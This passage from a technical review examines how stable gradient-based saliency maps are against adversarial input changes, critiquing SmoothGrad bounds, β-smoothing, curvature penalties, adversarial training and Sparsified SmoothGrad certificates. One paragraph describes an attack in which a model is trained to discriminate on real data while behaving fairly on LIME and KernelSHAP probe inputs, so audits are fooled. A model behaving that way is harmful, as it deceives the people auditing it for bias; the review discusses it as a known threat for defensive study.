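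The other error is in Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues. According to the theorem, if f has a Lipschitz constant L near x, the unsmoothed saliency map has a local Lipschitz constant proportional to L. The function |x| is a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, the slope changes by 2 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 1,000, and this ratio grows without bound as the two points approach zero.

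Smooth functions violate the theorem too. The rippled line x + 0.1 sin(50x) has L = 6, and its slope changes at a rate of up to 250. For x + 0.05 sin(100x), L is still 6, but the rate reaches 500. Making the ripples finer while keeping L at 6 raises this rate without limit.

The proof takes the neighbour x* at which the ratio is largest and shows that this ratio is at most 2L/‖x − x*‖. It then treats ‖x − x*‖ as a constant, although x* can be arbitrarily close to x. Limiting a function's slope does not limit how fast the slope changes. Smoothing is useful because it replaces the vanishing distance with σ, which gives SmoothGrad a constant proportional to L, namely 0.80L/σ if L bounds the slope everywhere.

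Wang and colleagues use their theorem to derive a noise level above which SmoothGrad's upper bound is smaller than the saliency map's. Comparing upper bounds does not show which map is steadier. For example, take the function |x| capped at 10, with neighbours within 0.5 of x = 1. Their condition requires σ above 2.24. At σ = 2.5, the SmoothGrad slope changes at a rate of 0.29, while the saliency map doesn't change at all in this neighbourhood, because smoothing spreads the effect of the kink at x = 0 to places where the original gradient was constant.

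### How far the guarantee reaches

Two vectors of length at most G differ by at most 2G. The bound 0.80Gr/σ reaches 2G at r = 2.5σ, so it no longer restricts the map beyond that distance. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, that distance is 0.5.

Attacks on photographs are much longer. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 8/255 moves the image by 12.2, or 61σ. The noise vector is longer, typically 78, but it spreads over all 150,528 directions and has a standard deviation of σ in each, while an attack can put its whole length into the direction that most changes the explanation.

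An artificial model demonstrates the problem. Its score is the average brightness of the photograph's brighter half. Suppose the right half is brighter by one unit out of 255. Raising every value on the left by one unit and lowering every value on the right by one makes the left half brighter by one unit and leaves the score unchanged. Nobody could see the change, but the saliency map moves from the right half to the left.

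SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives almost the same answer. Averaging 75,264 values nearly cancels the noise, so the brightness difference between the halves varies by only about 0.26 units. The right half is brighter in more than 99.99% of the noisy copies before the change and in fewer than 0.01% after it. The expected SmoothGrad map therefore moves almost entirely from one half to the other. Independent pixel noise has little effect on decisions that pool many pixels, although it does blur those that depend on single pixels.

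Certificates for predictions also cover distances comparable to σ, such as the radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5 in the earlier example. The guarantees for SmoothGrad thus hold only over short distances. If SmoothGrad resists larger attacks on photographs, the reason must be properties of trained networks that the bounds do not use.

The bounds also assume that the model stays fixed while the input changes. Sarpong and Commey describe a different attack, in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real data but give unbiased outputs on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so that the explanations from these methods look harmless. A Lipschitz bound doesn't protect against this attack, because a misleading map can still be stable.

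### Small gradients and the order of features

Even within its range, a limit on absolute change is a poor guide to how much a heatmap will change, because that depends on the change relative to the size of the map. Dividing a network's score by 100 also divides G and the Lipschitz constant by 100, but leaves a heatmap scaled to its own largest value unchanged.

Suppose two features have scores of 1.1 and 1.0. A change of 0.01 in each cannot reverse their order. If the scores are 0.011 and 0.010, it can. Ghorbani and colleagues write the relative change in the score of feature i, for a small input change δ, as

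(Hδ)ᵢ / (∇f)ᵢ,

where H is the Hessian. A bound on the change limits the numerator, but the fraction can still be large if the denominator is near zero.

They illustrate this with a model that applies one non-linear function to a weighted sum, f(x) = g(w·x), and show that the relative change can grow with the number of features. In this model, however, the relative change is the same for every feature, so the whole map scales together and neither the ranking nor the normalised map changes. An attack can change the ranking only if the model combines at least two different sets of weights, as in the brightness example.

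Reversing the order of two features in a SmoothGrad map requires the map to change by at least the gap between their scores divided by √2. By the Lipschitz bound, no input change shorter than 0.89σ·gap/G can do that. For a photograph, a map of length G spread over 150,528 entries has a typical entry of 0.0026G. If two scores differ by that much, their order is guaranteed only for input changes shorter than 0.0023σ. At σ = 0.2, this limit is smaller than a change of one unit out of 255 in a single pixel value.

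*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) also focuses on score gaps, measuring the "thickness" of a ranking by the expected gap between two features' scores in a neighbourhood of the input. It counts only pairs with one feature inside the top K and one outside, because the order of the remaining features matters little to a viewer. Guarantees for the top-ranked pixels require methods that deal with ranks directly.

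Smoothing can make the gradient's change larger relative to its length, because gradients that cancel have a short average. If the gradient of f_σ is at least m long at both inputs, its direction changes by at most 0.80Gr/(σm). Here m plays the same role as c in the bound of Dombrowski and colleagues. If m is a tenth of G, this limit is ten times as large as when m equals G.

A smoothed model has short gradients where its predictions are confident. The proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning* implies that the gradient of a smoothed probability p has a length of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard bell curve. This bound is 0.40/σ for p = 0.5 but only 0.027/σ for p = 0.99. A map of a confident prediction can therefore be very stable in absolute terms because the gradient itself is small.

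### Tests on tabular data and photographs

Agarwal and colleagues found shrinking differences between the explanations of neighbouring points, which agrees with the theory, but their test was mild. They drew the neighbours with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and computed the explanations with σ = 1. With 15 features, a neighbour is typically 0.39 away, and at that distance the corrected bound limits the change to 0.31G. They did not search for the worst neighbour or include the plain gradient, so the experiment cannot show how much smoothing helped.

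On the bankruptcy data, the explanations also became stable with fewer samples when the noise was smaller, although the theorem gives a larger Lipschitz constant for smaller noise. This is probably because smaller noise keeps the samples close together, where a smooth network's gradients are nearly equal, so the sampling error is smaller.

Wang and colleagues attacked pretrained and normally trained networks. They tested a ResNet-20 on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and the Flower dataset, and a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images from ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. SmoothGrad averaged 50 samples, with noise of 10% of the pixel range for the two smaller datasets and 20% for ImageNet. The team also tested uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise.

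They report areas under curves that run over the logarithm of the attack size, with a width of 3. Dividing these areas by 3 gives averages over the attack sizes. For attacks that aimed to displace the highest-ranked pixels, the averages were:

| Images | Measure | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top-20 overlap | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
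| CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Flower | Top-80 overlap | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Flower | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Flower | Cosine distance | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | Top-1,000 overlap | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | Rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
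| ImageNet | Cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Higher overlap, higher correlation and lower cosine distance, which measures the change in the map's direction, all mean a steadier map. Smoothing helped most on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad nearly doubled the overlap and halved the cosine distance, though more than half of the top 1,000 pixels still changed on average. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was small, and SmoothGrad had a lower rank correlation than the plain saliency map.

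The overlap of 0.98 for uniform noise on CIFAR-10 is hard to believe, because the noise was at most 4 units out of 255 and the other two measures are almost the same as for the saliency map. It is also unclear what the overlap figures measure. Wang and colleagues describe an intersection of the top-ranked pixels, but their formula adds up the attacked map's scores on the pixels that originally ranked highest. The other two measures do not have this problem.

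The Lipschitz bounds do not apply directly to these maps, because all except Integrated Gradients were gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients already includes a similar factor. The attacks were also far outside the bounds' useful range. On ImageNet, even a change of 2 units to every value amounts to about 15σ if the image uses the full pixel range.

Wang and colleagues then attacked only the saliency map on 200 ImageNet images and measured how much the other methods' maps changed. The overlap for SmoothGrad was 0.47, compared with 0.46 when they attacked SmoothGrad directly. For Integrated Gradients it was 0.34, compared with 0.35. They conclude that attacks transfer less to smoothed maps, which the figures support. But attacking SmoothGrad directly should have reduced its overlap clearly more than attacking the saliency map did. The difference was only 0.01, which suggests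 that the direct attack was weak and that a stronger one might reduce the overlap further.

Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked SmoothGrad directly on 100 images, averaging over 10 noisy copies of each. The resulting maps resembled the target less closely than in attacks on the plain gradient, and the changes to the images were at least as large. When the attack targeted the plain gradient instead, applying SmoothGrad with increasing noise gradually restored the original map.

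Past some point, however, adding more noise can make an explanation less faithful to the model. Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST digits from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, but their infidelity, the error in predicting how the score responds to perturbations, fell at first and then rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both measures.

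## Defences that lower the curvature of the network

SmoothGrad makes an explanation more stable by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. Other defences change the network, either by replacing its ReLU units with a smooth approximation while computing the explanation or by training it so that its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. These defences do not protect against a model that someone has altered to give misleading explanations.

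### β-smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing in the same paper as their attacks. The method keeps the original ReLU network for prediction and computes the explanation on a copy with the same weights, in which a softplus unit, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), replaces every ReLU. Lowering β makes each unit bend more gradually, which lowers the curvature bound. A β of around 1 worked well in their experiments.

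Their Theorem 2 connects this method to SmoothGrad for a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, w·x), using noise from a logistic distribution instead of a Gaussian. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails.

1. As with Gaussian noise, the averaged gradient is w times the probability that the unit is active.
2. This probability depends only on the component of the noise along w. Suppose that component has the logistic density b/(exp(bu/2) + exp(−bu/2))², where a larger b means less noise.
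3. The cumulative distribution function of this noise is S(bu), where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Since x lies at a distance w·x/‖w‖ from the border where the unit switches on, the averaged gradient is w·S(b w·x/‖w‖).
4. The gradient of a softplus unit with sharpness β is w·S(β w·x). The two are equal when β = b/‖w‖.

For this unit, one backward pass through the softplus copy gives exactly what SmoothGrad would give with infinitely many samples of logistic noise. The noise must be logistic along w, which independent logistic noise on every feature does not generally achieve. If w spreads its weight over many features, the noise along w is a sum of many terms and is close to Gaussian.

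With Gaussian noise, the averaged gradient of the unit is w·Φ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)), as derived earlier. This is also an S-shaped ramp, so a suitable σ makes it nearly match the softplus gradient. When ‖w‖ = 1, the softplus unit outputs (ln 2)/β at the border and the Gaussian-smoothed ReLU outputs σ/√(2π). These are equal if σ = 1.74/β, which is the match Dombrowski and colleagues use, although they call this number a variance. Matching the standard deviations of the two noise distributions instead gives σ = 1.81/β. The two gradients differ by at most 1.4% of w under the first match and 2.3% under the second.

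### Why the match stops at one unit

For a unit with weight norm ‖w‖, the matching noise level is 1.74/(β‖w‖), so a single β smooths units with different weight norms by different amounts. With β = 1, a unit with ‖w‖ = 10 behaves as if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.17, and a unit with ‖w‖ = 1 as if it were 1.74. For pixel values with a range of 1, a standard deviation of 1.74 is larger than the whole range, while SmoothGrad usually uses 10 to 20% of it. Even in a network with one hidden layer, β-smoothing matches SmoothGrad only if every unit has the same weight norm or its own β.

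Depth makes the discrepancy larger. Suppose a network applies a ReLU 16 times in a row. The first ReLU's output is never negative, so the other 15 change nothing. At x = 0, half of the noisy copies are positive, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 0.5 at any noise level. With softplus units, however, each one changes the function again. Sixteen in a row compute (1/β) log(16 + exp(βx)), which has a slope of 1/17 at x = 0 for every β.

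Dombrowski and colleagues state that their theorem holds only for one layer. For deeper networks, they observe that the maps from SmoothGrad and β-smoothing look similar and are both much less noisy than the plain gradient. But β-smoothing explains a different network from the one that makes the prediction, and when the network is deep, the explained network also differs from f_σ.

The method also requires a network with ReLUs. In a vision transformer with GELU units, the activation is already smooth, so one would have to make its bend more gradual.

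### Attacks on β-smoothed explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues first applied β-smoothing to images that they had already manipulated. As they lowered β, the explanation correlated less with the attacker's target and more with the original map. This worked for all six explanation methods they had attacked, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which the theorem does not cover.

An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the smoothed explanation instead. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this, the manipulated maps resembled the target much less than in attacks on the plain gradient. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad resisted about equally well. β-smoothing probably did not resist by making the search for manipulated images harder. The search needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network, so the team already replaced ReLUs with softplus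 units when searching. The β-smoothed network has usable second derivatives without this replacement.

β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total. The SmoothDiff method of Hill and colleagues is also cheap, but it approximates the average gradient of the original ReLU network and not the gradient of a softplus copy.

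### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

If one can retrain the network, one can make the gradient itself steadier. For a short input change δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. This change has length at most ‖δ‖ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty on an eigenvalue to the training objective, a method they call Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR).

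Because the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero within each region, Wang and colleagues use the Hessian of the training loss, which the softmax makes curved:

H̃ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. For each training image, the objective is

classification loss + γ · (largest eigenvalue of H̃),

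where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, H̃ has 3,072 rows and columns, but a matrix with one row and column per class has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the computation needs only a 10 by 10 matrix.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the probability of one class and g is the gradient of the difference between the logits. The network can reduce the penalty by shortening g or by becoming more confident. Neither directly prevents the gradient from changing direction at a kink, although shorter gradients on both sides make the jump smaller. Heatmaps depend on the gradient's direction and not its length, so the theory gives little reason to expect SSR to make them steadier. The support for SSR comes from the experiments.

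Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the explanations of 500 images. For comparison, they used adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attacker has altered to increase the loss, and IG-NORM, which penalises changes in Integrated Gradients. For attacks on the highest-ranked pixels, the averages over attack sizes from 2 to 16 units out of 255 were:

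| Training | Saliency map, cosine distance | Saliency map, rank correlation | SmoothGrad, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

SSR reduced the cosine distance of the saliency map by about a third. On these images, it helped much more than applying SmoothGrad to the normally trained network, and combining the two worked better still. For the attack that steers a map toward a chosen target, SSR lowered the distance from 0.24 to 0.14.

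IG-NORM gave by far the steadiest maps, but its network reached only 49.5% accuracy on the training images, compared with 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and reported the best result from several attempts. An epoch took 0.44 hours with IG-NORM, 0.24 with adversarial training and 0.18 with SSR.

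All three accuracies are for training images, so they do not show how much SSR lowers accuracy on new images. After 25 epochs, tripling the strength of the penalty reduced training accuracy from 81% to 62%, and on some measures the maps were no steadier. The comparison may also be unfair to adversarial training, because Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training protected explanations much better when they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255.

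### Weight decay, softplus and the whole Hessian

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) moved from changing the explanation to changing how the network is trained. If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H*, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of the path between two inputs. Unlike their earlier curvature bound, this one holds even if the score changes along the path.

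For a fully connected network with softplus units, they bound this norm by a sum of products of the layers' weight norms, multiplied by β/4. This suggested three measures, which they combined:

- Weight decay adds λ times each weight to that weight's gradient during training, which pulls the weights toward zero.
- Softplus units replace the ReLUs from the start of training, so the network that makes the predictions is also the one that the map explains.
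- Hessian minimisation adds ζ‖H‖² to the loss for each training image, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm and ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass per input value. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a random vector v with independent standard Gaussian entries, compute v·∇f(x), and differentiate the result to get Hv. The average of ‖Hv‖² over v equals ‖H‖², so a single v gives an unbiased estimate using two backward passes.

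Weight decay and a lower β have overlapping effects in a softplus network. Halving the weights into a unit halves its output and changes the shape of its bend as halving β would. In a ReLU network, halving the weights leaves the shape unchanged and only rescales the score, so a smaller bound could mean only a fainter map. Rescaling can't fully explain the experimental results, though, because stronger weight decay still made the maps steadier as measured by correlation, which ignores scale. The decay must therefore have changed which function the network learned.

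The team trained 120 softplus networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings, in addition to ReLU networks. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 test images and correlated the maps of the clean and noisy versions:

| Explanation | Ordinary network | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
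| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The loss in accuracy was small at moderate settings. The best networks classified 88% of the test images correctly, and every network without weight decay stayed below 86.5%, so some weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Accuracy dropped sharply when λ exceeded 0.01, dropped slightly when β was below 5, and also fell when ζ was large.

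The main weakness of these experiments is that they test with random noise, which is much weaker than an attack. Small noise with standard deviation σ typically changes the gradient by σ‖H‖, and Hessian minimisation reduces ‖H‖. An attacker would move in the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 eigenvalues of 0.5. Random noise would change the gradient by about 29σ, while an attack of the same length could change it by 554σ. Removing all the small eigenvalues would reduce the effect of the noise by two thirds and leave the attack as strong as before. Wang and colleagues penalise only the largest eigenvalue and test against attacks, which is a more relevant combination, but they use the Hessian of the loss instead of the Hessian of the explained score.

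### Adversarial training

Adversarial training for classification makes a network less sensitive to its input, but it barely protected explanations in a test on MNIST digits. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the saliency maps of a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. They measured the overlap between the top quarter of pixels before and after the attack. The overlap was 57.3% for the normal network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, while two unrelated rankings would overlap by 25%.

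Attacks on explanations do not change the predicted class, so a network can resist every attack on its predictions and still have a gradient that changes direction quickly as the input changes. In the earlier one-dimensional example of the rippled line, limiting the slope likewise did not limit how fast the slope changed.

Levine and colleagues then aimed the training at the explanation itself. After each batch, they searched for a new altered image x̃ whose map differed as much as possible from that of x, and minimised

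classification loss + λ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²,

where g is the map of absolute derivatives, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ now sets the strength of this penalty. The overlap under the same attack rose above 80%. Even a very large λ reduced classification accuracy only slightly, and the maps of unaltered digits also looked better.

This penalty is closely related to the Hessian penalties. For a small change δ, and ignoring the scaling of the maps, it is approximately ‖Hδ‖² in the worst direction the search can find, whereas Hessian minimisation averages ‖Hv‖² over random directions. It can also detect a bend away from the training image that the Hessian at that image may miss. But the search adds a lot of computation to training, with up to 15 steps from each of three starting points. Training and testing also used the same kind of attack, so the result is weaker evidence about other attacks.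 MNIST is an easy task as well. A linear model has constant gradients, and a network can get closer to linear on digits than on photographs without losing much accuracy.

Ordinary adversarial training helped more on ImageNet than in Levine and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training with changes of up to 8 units out of 255. The average cosine distance of its saliency maps was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the normally trained network, and the rank correlation was 0.90 instead of 0.58. SmoothGrad reduced the normal network's cosine distance only to 0.16. The size of the attacks may be one reason the results differ. Levine and colleagues allowed changes with a length of 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, while a whole MNIST image typically has a length of 28 in the same units. Wang and colleagues kept most of their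 attacks within the range that the network had trained against.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a smoothing block placed after the network's first block of layers. In the smoothing block, a fixed Gaussian filter blurs each channel of the feature maps. A learned layer then mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the unblurred ones. This spatial blurring is different from SmoothGrad's smoothing.

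The paper motivates the design by deriving a curvature bound for a model that applies one activation function to a weighted sum w·x. Between two inputs, this model's saliency map changes by at most the distance between them times ‖w‖² times the largest second derivative of the activation. However, as in the similar model of Ghorbani and colleagues, changing the input only rescales the whole map, so the bound is unrelated to which features rank highest.

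The experiments compared three kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The last column gives the plain gradient's relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative output stability |
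|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Normal | 89.9% | 9.5% | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, with smoothing block | 80.3% | 66.8% | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with smoothing block | 80.8% | 53.9% | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Normal | 96.3% | 1.6% | 2.74 |
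| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, with smoothing block | 66.6% | 13.5% | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under Gaussian noise, and adding the smoothing block made them even steadier. However, adversarial training worsened relative output stability. The smoothing block reversed part of that decline, but very little of it on CIFAR-10, and normal training still scored best on every dataset. These scores are hard to interpret because the metric divides the change in the maps by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, which can worsen the score even if the maps are no less steady.

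In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the network with the smoothing block as more sufficient and trustworthy. But the block lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two easier datasets and by almost 30 on ImageNette. Dombrowski and colleagues lost far less accuracy with moderate weight decay and softplus units. The paper measures the stability of explanations with random noise, so it doesn't show how well the smoothing block protects them against deliberate attacks.

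Limiting the slope of the network may be enough for explanations that compare scores instead of using gradients. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a lower bound, which depends on the smoothness of the model, on how often an explanation method gives similar explanations for similar inputs. On simulated data, retraining a network with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant made its SHAP explanations more similar at neighbouring points. SHAP credits features according to how the score changes when they are removed, so the credits change slowly if the score does. For a saliency map to be stable, the gradient must also change slowly.

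### Independent tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from the teams that proposed the defences. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) evaluated methods that smooth the explanation map and methods that smooth the network's decision surface. Compared with the plain gradient, smoothing improved the explanations in some settings and worsened them in others, so users cannot assume that a steadier map is a better one.

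Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, scored popular methods on how well their explanations generalise and found that smoothing with SmoothGrad significantly improved the scores. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, compared LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP on their stability, whether their explanations match what users expect, and whether users can improve a model with them. Galinkin concluded that current methods are insufficient and that relying on them may be worse than not using them. The two results are compatible, since smoothing can improve explanations without making them good enough to rely on.

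Ajalloeian and colleagues also tested robustness and found that smoothed explanations resist mainly additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel value. All the attacks described above are additive. Non-additive attacks change the image in other ways, such as warping it slightly. Ajalloeian and colleagues could still manipulate the smoothed explanations by combining the two kinds of attack.

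This result is consistent with the theory behind the defences. Curvature bounds limit how much a map changes per unit of Euclidean distance, but an unnoticeable warp can move an image a large distance. An extreme example is a 224 by 224 colour image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 150,528 values by the full range, a distance of 388, although the picture looks the same. The earlier attack of 8 units out of 255 on every value moves the image a distance of only 12.

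## Certificates for the top-ranked pixels

SmoothGrad and the defences that lower curvature made maps steadier in tests, but tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. A certificate covers every input change up to a stated Euclidean length ρ. Levine and colleagues derived one for attribution maps by applying Cohen and colleagues' argument for predictions to each entry of a map.

### How far an averaged entry can move

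Let hᵢ(x) be the score of feature i in some attribution map, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let mᵢ(x) = E[hᵢ(x + ε)] be its average over Gaussian noise ε. The bound already given for smoothed scores applies to each entry of the map, so Φ⁻¹(mᵢ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. An input change of length ρ therefore changes Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) by at most ρ/σ, regardless of the network or the number of features.

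Levine and colleagues prove this by turning scores into votes. For each noisy copy, they toss a coin that lands heads with probability hᵢ. The overall probability of heads is mᵢ, and the result of Cohen and colleagues on vote shares holds for coins as well as for classifiers. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* contains an independent and shorter proof, which works with slopes:

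1. Write p for mᵢ(x). By the noise-times-value formula, the slope of mᵢ along a unit vector v is E[(v·ε) hᵢ(x + ε)]/σ².
2. Among all scores between 0 and 1 with average p, this slope is largest for the score that is 1 wherever v·ε exceeds some threshold and 0 elsewhere.
3. For that score, the slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard bell curve.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) is at most the product of the two, which is 1/σ.

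### Keeping one entry above another

In the worst case, an attack lowers Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) by ρ/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(mⱼ) by the same amount. Entry i still stays at least as high as entry j if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(mᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ mⱼ.

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, 2ρ/σ is 0.3. For an entry that averages 0.60, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253. Subtracting 0.3 gives −0.047, and Φ(−0.047) is 0.48. The entry therefore stays above every entry that averages 0.48 or less. In the worst case, the 0.60 average falls and the 0.48 average rises until both are 0.54.

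The required gap is widest in the middle of the scale. It is 0.12 for an entry at 0.60 but only 0.01 for one at 0.99. The rule is conservative because it assumes a single input change can have the worst possible effect on both entries at once.

### From pairs to the top K

A viewer mostly cares whether the highlighted pixels stay highlighted, so Levine and colleagues turn the rule for pairs into a bound on top-K overlap. With the entries sorted from highest to lowest, the certificate is the largest number i, up to K, for which the rule guarantees that the entry at rank i stays above the entry at rank 2K − i. At least i of the top K entries then remain in the top K.

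Suppose K = 10 and the rule keeps the entry at rank 7 above the one at rank 13. It then keeps all of the top seven above everything from rank 13 down. If fewer than seven of the original top ten survived an attack, at least four newcomers would have replaced the others. The newcomers come from rank 11 or lower, so at least one comes from rank 14 or lower. But each of the original top seven still scores at least as high as that newcomer, so all seven must be in the new top ten too, which is a contradiction. (This assumes that no two entries tie.)

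### The sampling correction

The rule uses exact averages, but a user only has averages over n noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, all d sampled entries lie within

c = √(ln(2d/δ)/(2n))

of their exact values. To be safe, one subtracts c from the higher entry before applying the rule, and afterwards subtracts c again to allow for the error in the lower entry. For a photograph with 150,528 values and a confidence of 95%, the correction has the following effect:

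| Noisy copies | Correction c | An entry averaging 0.60 stays above entries up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.30 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 |

With the 50 copies that SmoothGrad users typically take, two entries must differ by at least 0.79 for the rule to rank one above the other, even if the image is unchanged. For ρ = 0.03, an entry must average at least 0.91 to rank above an entry that averages zero, so in practice 50 copies are too few to certify anything. Levine and colleagues used up to 8,192 copies, which takes about 160 times as many backward passes.

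The corrected guarantee compares the sampled map of the original image with the expected map of the altered one. Sampling the altered image's map as well adds a second error, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Why SmoothGrad's own certificate is empty

The lemma requires scores between 0 and 1, but derivatives can be negative or larger than 1. If no derivative exceeds G in size, we can shift and rescale them from [−G, G] to [0, 1], and their average is then the gradient of f_σ with the same shift and scale applied. However, at σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, two entries near zero would have to differ by 0.24G for the lemma to certify their order. A typical entry in a photograph's map is at most about 0.0026G, so the certificate is useless.

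Levine and colleagues instead took absolute derivatives and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds were still vacuous because a few very large derivatives set the scale and leave most of the others close to zero. If two entries average 0.02 and 0.01, for example, even the correction for 8,192 copies is larger than either. Squaring the derivatives, as SmoothGrad-Squared does, pushes small entries even closer to zero. The best certificate for that variant covered 0.023% of the top K.

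### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine and colleagues solved this problem by discarding the sizes of the derivatives. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, works as follows:

1. Compute the map of absolute derivatives at each noisy copy.
2. Set the highest-ranked fraction τ of the entries to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Average the resulting maps.

Each final entry is the share of noisy copies in which the feature ranked among the top features. These shares can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the gaps between them can be much larger than the sampling correction.

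Counting votes also gives a guarantee for single features. If a feature's median rank is within the top fraction τ, it is in that fraction in at least half of the copies, so its entry is at least 0.5. With 8,192 copies, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the feature stays above every feature whose entry was at most 0.32, after any attack of length ρ. The entries add up to τd, so fewer than τd/0.32 of them can exceed 0.32. For τ = 0.1, the feature therefore stays within the top 31%. This guarantee is loose, since a feature that usually ranks in the top 10% could drop well below that without violating it.

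The sparsified map is hard to test because its zeros and ones give an attacker no useful derivative to follow, so Levine and colleagues also defined a relaxed version. It sets the top fraction γ of entries to 1, sets everything below the top fraction τ to 0, and divides the entries in between by the value at the γ cut-off. With γ = 0.01, the certificates were only slightly worse than for the sparsified map. With γ = 0, the largest entry again sets the scale, and the certificates were vacuous.

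### The certified map is not the gradient of a smoothed model

Sparsified SmoothGrad resembles hard smoothing, which counts votes, whereas SmoothGrad corresponds to soft smoothing. SmoothGrad equals ∇f_σ, but sparsified SmoothGrad generally does not. For example, if f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and τ = 1/2, the sparsified map is (1, 0), while ∇f_σ is (3, 1) at every noise level.

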